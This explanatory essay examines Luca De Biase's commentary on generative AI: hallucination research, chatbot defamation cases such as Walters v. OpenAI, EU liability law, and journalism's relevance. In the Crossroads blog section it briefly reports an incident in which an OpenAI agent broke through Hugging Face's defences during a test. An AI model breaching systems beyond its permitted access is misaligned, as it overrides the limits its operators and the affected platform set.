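# Luca De Biase's commentary on generative AI after ChatGPT

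## Who Luca De Biase is and where he writes about AI

Luca De Biase is an Italian journalist and writer who covers innovation for Il Sole 24 Ore, Italy's main financial newspaper. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, he has written regularly about generative AI, software that produces text, images, sound or code from patterns learned in large collections of data. He usually writes about how this software affects the information citizens rely on, and who profits from the change.

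Luca De Biase came to AI from history and journalism. Martini's profile for Bocconi University in Milan, *Back to the Future of Media*, describes De Biase, a Bocconi graduate, as a historian by background who takes the long view because it separates passing fads from true innovations. He has written for Corriere della Sera, La Stampa, L'Espresso and Panorama, among others, according to Edge's profile, *Luca De Biase*. He founded Nòva, Il Sole 24 Ore's innovation section, in 2005, according to Re-Imagine Europa's *Luca De Biase*, and he ran it for years. By February 2023, when Il Sole 24 Ore last updated its author page, *Luca De Biase*, he had left that job and become a columnist. Most of what he now publishes on AI is therefore argument, with some reporting.

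De Biase also teaches. Festival dell'Economia's *Luca De Biase* lists him as an adjunct professor at Pisa, at Modena and Reggio Emilia, and at Luiss in Rome, and as an author and voice on the public radio channel Rai Radio 3. He teaches knowledge management at Pisa and digital citizenship at Modena and Reggio Emilia, according to *Luca De Biase*, a profile from SISSA, the graduate science school in Trieste where he has also taught. Some of these profiles are undated, so he may no longer hold all of these posts.

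De Biase has also worked on policy. He sat on the Chamber of Deputies' commission on internet rights and chaired a government working group on online hate speech until January 2021. Imminent's *Luca De Biase* lists his post as chair and gives his title at Imminent as editorial director. Imminent is the research centre of Translated, a company that sells translation services built partly on AI, so De Biase criticises the large AI companies while having a professional tie to a smaller firm in the same business.

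De Biase published "Il lavoro del futuro" ("The Work of the Future") in 2018, "Eppur s'innova" ("And Yet We Innovate", a play on the words attributed to Galileo) in 2022, and "Il codice del futuro" ("The Code of the Future") in 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's release. His 2026 book "Fondazione" develops the idea of an "artificial civilisation", a society organised around AI as its technology of knowledge.

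### Columns, blogs and a newsletter

De Biase's columns in Il Sole 24 Ore reach his largest audience, but some are not free to read because the newspaper publishes them in its premium section, "24+". Of the nine most recent articles on his author page in late July 2026, five were premium. They dealt with OpenAI's conduct, the growth of data centres, European technological sovereignty, Elon Musk's businesses and the contest between technology companies and states over money. The other four covered AI in medicine, a European code on manipulated images, skills in companies, and teenagers on social media. The sample is small, but the premium articles are mostly the ones about corporate power. People who read only the free articles will see more of his media criticism than his business commentary, and may underrate how much economics there is in his view of AI.

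De Biase's blog, Crossroads, is open to non-subscribers. It is part of Nòva100, a platform within Il Sole 24 Ore that he promoted as a way to bring independent blogs together. On 22 July 2026 the newspaper ran his 24+ column about an OpenAI agent, a program that carries out tasks with little supervision, which had broken through the defences of the AI platform Hugging Face during a test. The next day, De Biase (2026) discussed the same incident on Crossroads in *L'uso dell'AI nella guerra alla realtà* ("The use of AI in the war on reality"). Readers without a subscription could get the outline of his position from the post, but not the column's wording or full argument. Because of this overlap, a column and a post about the same event count as one opinion.

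The blog has a category for AI and a very short self-description. "I look for the ideas that move the limits of the possible," De Biase writes in *Chi sono* ("Who I am"), adding that he also looks for facts, people and communities a little beyond those limits. The page links to his personal blog at debiase.com, which is also open, older and looser in tone, and partly in English. He also runs a newsletter on Substack, "Media Ecology". Reletter's directory entry *Media Ecology* lists 43 issues over six years, all of them free. He writes longer essays for professional bodies as well, including one in 2025 on the relevance of journalism. These give him room to define his terms, which he rarely has in a column.

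### Information as an environment

De Biase approached ChatGPT from the tradition of media ecology, to which he belongs. The American critic Neil Postman introduced the term in 1968. Media ecology holds that media not only carry messages but also form an environment in which people live, and that this environment affects what they notice, believe and decide. De Biase often calls this environment the infosphere.

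A short English post on his personal blog, from around the time of the Brexit vote in 2016, applies the idea to facts. De Biase writes that people complain that there are too many facts because filters fail, that true ones are hard to tell from false ones, and that facts lose their usefulness in a society whose members do not see them in the same way. He concludes that Brexit and post-truth politics are about "the end of facts as commons". A commons is a shared resource, such as a pasture or a fishery, that nobody maintains automatically. On this view, even a correct statistic on immigration has value in a debate only while both sides accept it.

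The post describes the damage more than its causes, which De Biase explored further in his teaching. In early 2016 he taught a course on media ecology at Bocconi, in which he asked students which platform controls the flow of information, with what algorithms and in whose interest. He argued that digital technology had shifted scarcity from space, memory and processing power to time, attention and relevance. He attributed information overload to a failure of filters, which people design. Social networks, he argued, help people find others they like, but members of a community also need to deal with people they do not particularly like when they have something to do together, and somebody has to build media for that purpose. Nexa, the internet research centre in Turin on whose board of trustees he has sat, also lists him as president of the scientific committee of MediaCivici, an association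 set up to study and improve the "information ecosystem" of social media.

His book "Homo Pluralis" (2015) raised the same concern. Its crucial question, according to the review *Luca De Biase* in the ProQuest database, is what happens if innovation in the infosphere outruns people's capacity to understand and control it. De Biase was not fatalistic, writing that computers may go faster but "humans can go further" because they are better at asking questions.

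De Biase kept using this framework after ChatGPT's release. In November 2025 he discussed media ecology in an interview with the scientist Riccardo Gallotti, and FBK's *Those who speak poorly, think poorly and live poorly* (2025) reports that the two went through proposals for changing the "rules of the game" to promote the quality of information. A recent issue of his newsletter calls the media system "inefficient and polluted".

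The ecological language makes it difficult to check the claim that the pollution is getting worse, because pollution in a media system, unlike nitrates in a river, has no agreed unit of measurement. The part of the idea that concerns incentives is easier to test. It predicts that rewarding a different kind of behaviour should change the quality of the information, and language models offer an unusually clear case of this.

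### How a language model works, and why it can be wrong so fluently

A large language model is a generative AI system trained to predict text, then usually trained further to answer questions and carry out tasks. Developers first gather and clean an immense number of examples from across the internet, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) treats as a separate stage from training. In pretraining, the model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every word or word fragment that could come next. A training algorithm compares those probabilities with the word that actually followed and adjusts the model's internal numbers to make that word slightly more likely. After a vast number of these adjustments, the model can write by repeatedly picking a likely next word and adding it to the text. Post-training then refines the model. In one common method, people compare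 pairs of answers, and further training makes answers like the ones they preferred more probable.

Nothing in the first of these stages marks a sentence as true or false. In an invented example, a town called Borgalto opened its library in 1926, but no text in the training data records the date. Asked when the library opened, a model replies, "The Borgalto library opened on 14 March 1911 in the former convent of Santa Chiara." The reply is plausible because the grammar is right, the date has the proper form, and many Italian libraries occupy old convents, but it is false. Researchers call this a hallucination, a false statement that a language model presents as fact.

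It is tempting to put this down to word-by-word prediction, as if the model were a telephone's autocomplete on a grand scale. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, reject that explanation. Human speakers also produce one word at a time, they point out, and their own analysis does not depend on next-word prediction at all. They start from a simpler task: given a plausible statement, say whether it is valid. Their test set is half valid statements and half random errors, and they turn any model into a judge by counting a statement as valid when the model gives it more than a certain probability. They then prove a lower bound for the model after pretraining:

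error rate ≥ 2 × (misjudgement rate) − (number of valid statements ÷ number of erroneous ones) − δ

The last term, δ, measures how badly the model's probabilities fit the training text around that threshold, and Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining makes it small. The middle term is also small when there are many ways to be wrong. The standard example is a birthday, which has 364 wrong dates for each right one. That leaves the misjudgement rate, which must be high for facts such as birthdays that, unlike spelling, follow no pattern. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training data appear there exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong, even if the data contain no errors.

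This does not make hallucination inevitable in every system. A program that always replied "I don't know" would never state a falsehood, though it would be useless. Kalai and colleagues argue that post-training does not teach models to say this more often because of the way models are tested. Most benchmarks, the standard exams on which developers compare models, give one point for a correct answer and zero for anything else. A model with a 30 per cent chance of guessing a date correctly scores 0.3 points on average by guessing and nothing by abstaining. If a wrong answer lost a point, the same guess would average −0.4 and abstaining would score better. They therefore propose changing the scoring of the main benchmarks instead of adding a few special tests for hallucination. De Biase had long made this kind of argument about incentives in media, and the team making it here includes researchers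 at OpenAI.

Human preferences have a similar effect. People who rate answers often favour confident, fluent ones over hedged ones, as *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes, so training on their ratings can reward sounding certain. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) summarises a more pessimistic result, a 2024 proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can match the truth on every possible input. This disagrees with Kalai's team less than it seems to, because Xu and colleagues count any departure from the correct answer as an error, while Kalai's team does not count an honest "I don't know". The Kalai team's definition is more useful to someone deciding whether to trust a chatbot. It is also more hopeful, since there is evidence that larger models have usable internal signals of their own uncertainty.

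Measured error rates have fallen, though unevenly. In OpenAI's 2025 chart *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, 12.9 per cent of claims by the older model GPT-4o were incorrect, against 4.5 per cent for GPT-5 in its slower "thinking" mode. Rates have changed less in programming. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) tested how often five models invent the names of software packages, the ready-made bundles of code that programmers install. Between 3.6 and 5.0 per cent of the packages mentioned did not exist, and the best of the five models did no better than the best model of 2024.

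The wording of a question also affects how often models make mistakes. *PhantomBench* (2026) tested six models, mostly small and no longer new, on invented terms. They went wrong 16.2 per cent of the time when asked whether a term existed and 33.4 per cent of the time when asked what it meant. Asking what a term means implies that it exists, and the models often answered as if it did. The models that most often declined to explain invented terms also tended to decline more often when the term was real.

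## 2023: plausible text, false statements and who answers for them

In early 2023, most likely in March, De Biase built a column for Nòva around a line he credited to the eighteenth-century playwright Carlo Goldoni, who supposedly had to write the plausible because nobody would believe the truth. The Italian word, *verosimile*, describes something that resembles the truth, whether or not it is true. The Italian news site Blitz Quotidiano discussed the column on the day it appeared. Its article is undated, but it mentions recent remarks on AI by the linguist Noam Chomsky, whose New York Times essay on ChatGPT came out on 8 March 2023, and does not mention the Italian data protection authority's order against ChatGPT at the end of that month.

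De Biase attributes ChatGPT's eloquence to statistical prediction, and its best results to thousands of people who earn a few dollars an hour correcting its answers. He concludes that ChatGPT is designed to produce plausible text rather than to tell true from false, because it is "a machine for conversing" and not for knowing.

Blitz Quotidiano illustrates this with an experiment by David Smerdon, an economist at the University of Queensland, who asked ChatGPT for the most cited economics paper in history. ChatGPT named "A Theory of Economic History" by Douglass North and Robert Thomas, which it said was published in the Journal of Economic History in 1969 and had more than 30,000 citations. No such paper exists, but most of the details are real. North and Thomas were economic historians who wrote together, the journal is a leading one in their field, and "A Theory of Economic History" is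 a book that the British economist John Hicks published in 1969. Someone who knew a little about the field might find the answer more convincing than an outsider would.

The comparison with Goldoni is imperfect, because a playwright who writes the plausible knows the truth and departs from it to suit an audience. De Biase's remark about a lack of interest in the difference comes closer. Three philosophers, Hicks, Humphries and Slater, have since defended a similar view in *ChatGPT is bullshit*. They apply Harry Frankfurt's account of bullshit as speech by someone who does not care whether it is true, unlike a liar, who has to keep track of the truth to hide it. They prefer "bullshit" to "hallucination" because it covers everything a model writes, including the sentences that happen to be correct.

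A model's indifference to truth is not a measure of how often it will be wrong. It can be right about the capital of France millions of times simply because the texts it learned from are right. Errors are more likely with facts like the birthdays in Kalai and colleagues' analysis. Most facts about private individuals are of this kind, including whether anyone has ever accused them of a crime.

### The articles with Finocchiaro and Pollicino

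De Biase worked out the legal consequences in a series of articles for Il Sole 24 Ore with the jurists Giusella Finocchiaro of the University of Bologna and Oreste Pollicino of Bocconi. All three signed the articles, so no sentence can be credited to De Biase alone, and the jurists presumably contributed more of the legal analysis.

The series opened on 24 February 2023 with *L'entusiasmo generativo, gli interrogativi etici e il rischio disinformazione* ("Generative enthusiasm, ethical questions and the risk of disinformation"). In it, Finocchiaro, De Biase and Pollicino wrote that people who asked ChatGPT to write about a subject they did not know found the result surprisingly interesting, while those who knew the subject were usually disappointed by the number of errors. If so, the readers most likely to rely on an answer are the least able to correct it. The three writers worried especially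 about lazy users who settle for a persuasive reply.

The European Union's draft AI Act offered little protection against this. It neither banned ChatGPT, as it did social scoring, nor classed it as a high-risk system that had to meet safety requirements. It gave users the right to know that they were dealing with an AI system but did not address disinformation. Finocchiaro and colleagues therefore turned to constitutional principles, including human dignity and a right to information that is at least reliable, if not always true. The final Act, adopted in 2024, added duties for the makers of general-purpose models but still gives no compensation to people harmed by false answers.

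The fourth article in the series, *Strumenti e consapevolezza necessari per proteggere i diritti degli europei* ("Tools and awareness needed to protect Europeans' rights"), appeared on 28 April, after two more in March. In it, De Biase, Finocchiaro and Pollicino (2023) wrote that Europe lacked rules that would unequivocally secure responsibility for AI applications. They thought education was needed even more than law, because ChatGPT's style leads people to believe unverified results.

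In July 2023 the three authors took a firmer position and held OpenAI responsible for the harm that ChatGPT's false statements cause. They discussed three people about whom ChatGPT had produced such statements.

As part of a research study, a lawyer in California asked ChatGPT to list legal scholars who had sexually harassed someone, and the list included Jonathan Turley, an American law professor. The answer described suggestive comments and an attempt to touch a student on a class trip to Alaska, and cited a March 2018 article in The Washington Post. The article did not exist, as the newspaper reported in *ChatGPT invented a sexual harassment scandal* (2023). ChatGPT also placed Turley at Georgetown, but he teaches at George Washington University.

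Brian Hood, the mayor of Hepburn Shire in Australia, had helped expose a bribery scandal at a banknote-printing company. ChatGPT described him as one of the culprits. His lawyers threatened to sue OpenAI for defamation, but Hood later dropped the matter.

Mark Walters, a radio host and gun-rights advocate in the United States, did sue. According to a filing in the Gwinnett County Superior Court (2025), the journalist Fred Riehl was using ChatGPT on 3 May 2023 while reporting on a lawsuit by the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, against Washington State's attorney general. He gave it a link to the complaint and asked for a summary. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025) recounts that ChatGPT first replied that it could not open the document. After several more attempts by Riehl, it produced a summary in which the foundation's treasurer, whom it named as Walters, was accused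 of embezzlement. The real complaint contained no such accusation.

In the cases of Turley and Walters, the first known reader was a professional who did not simply accept the answer. This limited the harm and is also how the falsehoods came to light. A person defamed by a newspaper will probably hear of it, because every copy carries the same error, but a chatbot's answer appears on one screen. An employer who turned down a job applicant because of a false answer might never tell the applicant why.

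### From a false statement to liability

The moral case for holding OpenAI responsible is simpler than the legal one. Under Article 2043 of the Italian Civil Code, anyone who intentionally or negligently causes another person unjust harm must compensate them. To use it against OpenAI, a claimant would first have to attribute the false statement to the company. That attribution seems reasonable, since a program has no legal personality and a user who asks an innocent question has not written the false answer. The claimant would then have to prove harm, a causal link and fault. Fault is the hardest to prove, because OpenAI knew that ChatGPT would make some false statements but could not have known which ones.

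Iurilli (2025) writes that Italian legal scholars have not resolved how to identify a single party responsible for what an AI system does. He also distinguishes ordinary tort claims from claims for breach of contract, which only a customer could normally bring. Turley, Hood and Walters were not suing over a service they had bought.

Finocchiaro and Pollicino (2023) were more confident that existing law could cope. In *Intelligenza artificiale, una sfida trans-oceanica e la corsa contro il tempo* ("Artificial intelligence, a transoceanic challenge and the race against time"), written without De Biase in September 2023, they returned to an old dispute about whether a new technology needs its own "law of the horse" or whether the general law of animals will do. They argued that general rules are enough for most questions and only a few need special ones. This partly reconciles the April article's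 complaint about missing rules with the July article's position that OpenAI was responsible.

### How Walters lost

The Walters case tested the general rules, though under American law. Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI without a trial on 19 May 2025, in what seems to have been the first lawsuit to allege that a chatbot produced defamatory content, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats Defamation Lawsuit Over ChatGPT Hallucination* (2025). She gave three grounds, any of which would have been a serious obstacle for Walters.

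Her first ground was that the answer had no defamatory meaning. Covington's *Georgia Court Dismisses Defamation Suit Against AI Developer OpenAI* (2025) explains that she considered what a reasonable reader in the journalist's position could have concluded. ChatGPT came with warnings about errors, and Riehl, who had used it before, knew that it made mistakes. He also knew about the real lawsuit and established within an hour and a half that the summary was false.

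Cason also found that OpenAI was not at fault. As a public figure, Walters had to prove "actual malice", which in American law means that the speaker knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. According to Gibson Dunn, the firm that represented OpenAI, he failed to prove actual malice or even negligence. The judge held that Walters could not recover any damages.

De Biase's account of ChatGPT could weaken the defamation claim against OpenAI. Knowing Machines' *Walters v. OpenAI* describes how the company defended itself by pointing to its disclaimers and suggesting that ChatGPT's outputs are "probabilistic" and so can never really count as statements of fact. De Biase's Goldoni column is close to this argument. If everybody understands that ChatGPT is a machine for conversing, a reasonable reader will not take its answers as fact, and so nobody has been defamed.

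The February and April articles contain the best reply, which is that many users do not understand this and the program's confident style encourages the misunderstanding. Pertosa takes a similar view in an Italian law review in August 2025, treating insufficient transparency, warnings and supervision as a defect in a chatbot even when nothing has technically broken. On this view, a warning in small print would be a weak defence if the rest of the product led people to ignore it. Riehl was not a credulous reader, so Cason did not need to decide how such an argument would apply to one.

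The Technology Law and Policy Clinic at New York University's law school had proposed a middle way. It urged the court to avoid "all-or-nothing" answers and to ask whether OpenAI could have used an alternative design that would have prevented the harm, according to Law360's *Amicus Warns Against Immunity, Lays Out Path Forward In ChatGPT Defamation Case* (2025). One such design is easy to imagine in Riehl's chat, since ChatGPT had already replied that it could not open the link. If it had kept to that answer, it would not have produced the summary that led to the lawsuit. The clinic's question fits De Biase's position better than strict liability for every falsehood does, because it focuses on choices that a company controls.

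The ruling comes from a trial court in one American state, so other courts need not follow it. A private citizen would have a much stronger claim than Walters if they lost a job because an employer believed ChatGPT. The court did not decide the case on Section 230, the 1996 law that generally shields American websites from liability for what their users post. Fortune (2025) reported in October that no court had yet ruled on whether this protection extends to text written by AI, and the question was still open when Reason's *This 1996 Law Protects Free Speech Online* (2026) appeared in January. The law's wording favours claimants, because it protects a company from responsibility for information that *another* party provides, and a chatbot's answer comes from the company's own product.

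A German court has taken a similar view. In *Maybe Section 230 doesn't shield AI companies from liability, after all*, the American AI critic Marcus reports that the court held companies liable for their chatbots' errors, and passes on a reader's suggestion that American law might lead to the same result. The July article's argument therefore looks stronger in Europe than in Georgia, although one German decision does not bind Italian courts either.

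### Two European directives

When De Biase and the jurists were writing, the European Commission had two liability proposals before the legislature: a new AI Liability Directive and a revision of the rules on defective products. It had presented both on 28 September 2022 (Proietti 2022, *Sistemi di intelligenza artificiale e responsabilità*).

The AI Liability Directive would have made it easier to sue without removing the need to prove fault. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. Once a claimant had shown fault, courts could in some circumstances have presumed that the fault caused the system's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. In *Responsabilità e intelligenza artificiale*, Bomprezzi treats the withdrawal as a change of approach by the European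 legislator.

The directive would probably have helped claimants like Walters only a little. The draft AI Act did not class ChatGPT as high-risk, so the directive's disclosure rule would probably not have applied. The presumption would have helped with causation, but there was little doubt that ChatGPT had produced the false summary. Walters failed on meaning, fault and damages, and under the directive he would still have had to prove fault.

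The revised Product Liability Directive became law in 2024 and covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026. It explicitly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person will have to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the maker was negligent. Courts may presume the defect or the causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult.

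This is a considerable change for people physically injured by an AI system, and it partly answers the April article's complaint about missing rules. It does little for someone in Turley's position, because the directive does not cover damage to reputation. It covers death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), property damage and the loss of data not used professionally. Someone who became ill after a false accusation might try to claim under it, but would face a recital stating that information is not a product.

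Defamation by chatbot therefore remains mostly a matter for national law in Europe and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which requires personal data to be accurate and entitles people to compensation for violations. The GDPR may give an Italian claimant a better chance, since it covers non-material harm.

Whether AI companies could pay for all their possible liabilities is a separate question. The Decoder reported that OpenAI had obtained only about $300 million of insurance for emerging AI risks and was considering setting aside investors' money to insure itself. Individual defamation awards would hardly strain a company of OpenAI's size. Insurers worry about very large verdicts and settlements, such as Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement.

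### Proofs that a computer can check

AI-written mathematics has since tested De Biase's claim about truth in a different way. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI-written proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, even slightly improving on the standard approximate solutions is extremely hard. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson discussed the proof that month in "The Mathocalypse". Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said that the proof introduces a completely new construction.

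OpenAI also released a version for Lean, a program that checks proofs. Lean accepts a proof only if each step follows by fixed rules from the axioms or from something already proved, so a persuasive style can't make up for an invalid step. People still have to confirm that the formal statement expresses the conjecture, but that is far less work than checking the argument.

If "not a machine for knowing" means that language models cannot produce new knowledge, the proof refutes it. De Biase's description fitted the ChatGPT of early 2023, which he was writing about, much better than it fits the systems of late 2026. A weaker version of his claim still holds, that training a model to write likely text does not by itself make the text true. In mathematics the guarantee comes from Lean, which checks a proof the same way regardless of who or what wrote it.

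Crediting only the checker would concede too much to De Biase, however, because developers can also use automatic checks during training, rewarding a model for answers that pass. Training then selects partly for correctness, and the model becomes better at producing correct proofs itself. In 2023 De Biase said that human correctors had improved ChatGPT's results. In mathematics and much of programming, a machine can now do part of their work without fatigue or a bias toward confident-sounding answers.

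This is harder to arrange for statements about the world, though some are nearly as easy to check as a proof. A program could have looked for North and Thomas's paper in a library catalogue, and one with access to the complaint could have searched it for Walters's name. Neither check requires much intelligence, and a chatbot with a search tool can now do both. But an accusation, unlike a proof, does not contain everything needed to check it. Whether a treasurer has embezzled money depends on accounts, witnesses and perhaps a trial, and better reasoning cannot supply evidence that a model does not have.

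De Biase's point is therefore strongest for news, biography and politics, where checking a claim means finding the evidence first. Riehl already knew about the lawsuit and still needed ninety minutes to reject a summary of it. Most people who use chatbots don't have his background or that much time.

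## 2025: journalism, misinformation and knowledge work

In his 2025 essay *Il problema della rilevanza del giornalismo* ("The problem of journalism's relevance"), De Biase asked whether the public still values journalists' work of finding the evidence that most chatbot users have no time to look for. The essay appeared in the third annual report on digital journalism from Italy's Order of Journalists, the profession's official body, by Bartoli, Rossano and colleagues.

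The essay is mainly about social media. De Biase mentions AI only once, near the end, in a summary of other people's views about journalism's future. The essay is still relevant to his commentary on generative AI because he explains in it what people need from a source of information. Broadcasters and auditors have since tested AI assistants on much the same things.

### How newspapers lost the public's attention

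De Biase sees newspapers and digital platforms competing for money, for the public's time and attention, and for relevance. He thinks the platforms have clearly won the first two contests and asks whether the third is still open.

His explanation begins with an idea he had taught at Bocconi in 2016, that scarcity had shifted from space to time and attention. Publishers had controlled space on the page and minutes on television, and the price of that space collapsed once digital technology made it practically unlimited. As the supply of things to read and watch grew, people needed help choosing, and platforms offered it. Platforms also presented everything in the same format, so a president's speech had to compete with a litter of kittens.

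To illustrate the result, De Biase writes that the world's newspapers took in about $140 billion in 2010 and $110 billion in 2020, while Google now earns more than $330 billion a year and makes a pre-tax profit of $111 billion. His source for the newspaper figures is a PwC outlook from June 2016, so the 2020 figure must be a forecast, although he presents it as a result. PwC's *Global entertainment and media outlook 2016–2020* combines five years of past data with five years of forecasts, and the press release, *A World of Differences* (2016), also gives the whole industry's 2020 revenue as a projection. PwC could not have allowed for the pandemic, which hurt newspaper advertising in 2020, so actual revenue was probably lower. That would widen the gap with Google, so De Biase's conclusion still holds.

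News then lost its place on social networks as well. Newspapers had followed their readers there, but recommendation algorithms promote whatever holds attention best. News articles held it less well than curiosities, conspicuous lies and outbursts of anger or fear, so the algorithms gradually stopped spreading the articles. De Biase calls this censorship in effect, though by his own account the companies wanted attention and had no particular wish to suppress news.

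Traffic to news sites from Facebook fell by 67 per cent over two years, and traffic from X fell by 50 per cent. De Biase takes these figures from a 2025 report by Newman and Cherubini for the Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at Oxford. He adds that the newspapers complained while nothing changed for the social networks, citing a statement by Meta, Facebook's owner, that only 3 per cent of Facebook posts in Canada contained links to news. Meta made this claim in an October 2022 post objecting to a law that would make it pay publishers, so it had a reason to make news look unimportant.

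De Biase also writes that 39 per cent of people avoid the news, citing the Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report 2024*, which covers 47 countries. He says they avoid it carefully because it makes them anxious. The survey counts everyone who avoids news "sometimes or often", so many of the 39 per cent still follow it. The institute also found that interest in news had halved in the United Kingdom since 2015 and fallen by a third in Argentina since 2017.

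De Biase finds some hope in the institute's finding that 59 per cent of respondents worry about telling true news from false. He infers that people still need reliable information about their health, savings and education as well as about politics. But he admits that behaviour in Italy does not yet reflect this. Time spent reading newspapers there fell by 10.9 per cent in 2024, while time on social networks rose by 0.1 per cent. If Italians spend about two hours a day on social networks, as he says, that rise is roughly seven seconds a day, so most of the time taken from newspapers probably went somewhere other than social networks.

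In another chapter of the report, Marco Pratellesi cites the American scholar Philip Meyer, who used survey data from 1972 to 2002 and found that newspaper reading fell by almost one percentage point a year. Facebook did not yet exist, which makes it harder to blame the platforms for starting the decline. Meyer attributed it mainly to younger generations reading less than older ones. Italian dailies sold about 5.6 million copies a day in 2004 and 1.3 million in the first half of 2024, so the platforms may well have made things worse. But even if Facebook promoted news again, newspapers would still have to win over people who never got into the habit of reading them.

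### What relevance means

De Biase first defines relevance as the quality of information that leads a person to change their behaviour. He adds that this is probably not enough, because the change should also be rational, based on evidence, and lead to the best possible decisions for the person and their community.

The two definitions can give opposite results. Suppose a false rumour spreads that a town's water is contaminated, and thousands of people buy bottled water. The rumour is relevant under the first definition but not the second. A researcher could measure relevance in the first sense by counting bottles sold, but a genuine warning from the health authority would produce the same count. The second definition distinguishes the rumour from the warning only for someone who already knows which is true.

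De Biase writes that information about what powerful people want changes readers' behaviour, whether they mean to comply or resist. He says propaganda does too, especially when it is presented as news or as a selection of news within entertainment. He therefore concludes that journalism can't base its strategy on relevance alone and must also win on credibility, legitimacy and usability. He doesn't define these terms, but usability clearly includes design, because he wants online places for good information to be as easy and enjoyable to use as social networks.

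The report's next chapter contains an awkward case for him. Gabriel Kahn, who teaches journalism at the University of Southern California, argues that American reporters did their job before the 2024 presidential election. Voters had plenty of facts about Donald Trump, including his criminal conviction, and elected him anyway. Kahn concludes that journalism lacked the public's trust.

Under De Biase's first definition, this reporting was irrelevant to everyone whose vote it did not change. That seems too strict. A voter can take accurate information seriously and still prefer the same candidate for other reasons, and a patient who reads a sound article about a medicine may keep taking it with more confidence. De Biase cares about well-reasoned decisions, so his definition would work better if it also covered information that improves the reasons for a decision without changing the decision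 itself.

### Journalism without newspapers

De Biase distinguishes journalism from newspapers and journalists. He defines it as an "artisanal but rigorous" discipline of research for documenting how things are, especially in current affairs. To serve the public, its method requires independence from sources, clear writing and an effort to document and verify facts objectively. Independence matters when the source is an AI company, and in 2026 De Biase criticised the story told about an OpenAI incident as opaque and useful mainly to Big Tech.

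De Biase writes that some newspapers have recovered and grown since the arrival of social networks, while others gave way to emotion, bias and the interests of their funders. People outside the profession can also practise journalism if they care about its method and use it to produce or share good information. He thinks this would benefit professionals too, because a public that practises journalism will better appreciate the work and leave more room for those who do it for a living.

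De Biase's examples of success are more conventional. Cavalcoli reports in *The Future of Journalism in an Age of Social Media* that De Biase named Il Post, an Italian online newspaper that has built a community of readers, and ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom that won a Pulitzer Prize three years after its founding. Both show that careful work can attract support, but we can't tell how often it does because De Biase does not compare them with careful publications that failed. Professional journalists run both, so they are weak evidence for what citizens can achieve outside a newsroom.

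De Biase's proposal of an alliance between citizens and professionals is more convincing than the idea that a method could spread without institutions to pay for it. Citizens can check a published claim or document something they have witnessed, but they seem less likely to replace a newspaper's investigations team. An investigation can take months and expose its author to lawsuits, and a newspaper can bear both more easily than a volunteer can.

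### AI in the essay and in newsrooms

De Biase mentions AI only once, in a list of five common views of journalism's future. "Declinists" expect journalism to keep declining. "Agnostics" value it as a way to build media brands that attract advertising. People with a sense of duty believe society needs a debate based on facts, and they want new companies to sustain it. "Technophiles" think AI can turn the immense amount of data online into objective, personalised and reliable information, so machines may sooner or later replace journalism. "Ecologists" believe good information depends on "infodiversity", a variety of approaches and platforms.

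He does not formally choose among them, but the ecologists' view is closest to his own background in media ecology. He uses it to argue for many experiments at once, supported by funding for start-ups, education and new business models. The forecast that machines could replace journalists is the technophiles', not his own.

De Biase defines journalism as a method that anyone may follow, but the essay does not consider whether a machine might follow it too. A program can already do part of the work of verification, such as comparing documents and checking names and dates. Independence is harder to achieve, because the company that runs the program may have commercial agreements with the publishers it cites and an interest in stories about its own industry.

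Elsewhere in the report, Bartoli and colleagues treat AI mainly as a newsroom tool that can take over repetitive tasks, speed up production and tailor articles to readers. They see a risk that careless use will make articles more alike and replace journalists' judgement. The Order's new code of conduct deals specifically with transparency and the journalist's control over AI. Cavalcoli cites a Reuters Institute survey in which 87 per cent of respondents thought that AI had completely or partly transformed newsrooms, though this measures their impressions and not how much work AI does.

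AI companies pay publishers little for their articles. Bartoli and colleagues put the income from licensing agreements at about 1 per cent of publishers' turnover. Under one such agreement, ChatGPT was to include attributed quotations, other content and links from GEDI, then the publisher of la Repubblica and La Stampa (OpenAI, 2024). Italian newspapers' daily sales fell by 9.2 per cent in one year.

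These agreements resemble newspapers' earlier dealings with Facebook, since publishers again supply material to a company that controls the audience. But Facebook could replace news with entertainment, while an AI assistant cannot answer questions about today's events unless someone has reported them. AI companies therefore have more reason than Facebook did to keep journalism alive, although each would benefit if someone else paid for it.

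### How often AI assistants get the news wrong

The technophile view depends on AI being reliable, which two tests in 2025 gave reason to doubt. The larger was *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, a study that the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, ran with the BBC. Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages, graded more than 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity to news questions. They checked whether each answer was accurate, gave proper sources and enough context, and distinguished opinion from fact.

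MediaPost's *AI Assistants Provide Answers Full Of Errors, Study Says* reports on a study that found at least one significant problem in 45 per cent of AI assistants' answers. Sources were missing, misleading or wrong in 31 per cent, and 20 per cent had major inaccuracies, including invented or outdated details. Gemini did worst, with significant problems in 76 per cent of its answers, mostly because of poor sourcing.

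Sourcing therefore failed more often than accuracy. De Biase's definition of journalism includes documentation, so an answer that nobody can trace does not qualify as journalism even when it is true. Someone who only wants to know who won an election may still not mind if a correct answer cites the wrong article. A companion guide by the EBU and BBC lists ways that sourcing fails, such as invented links and claims about sources that a reader can't verify. It also lists an over-confident tone, which Finocchiaro, De Biase and Pollicino had worried about in 2023.

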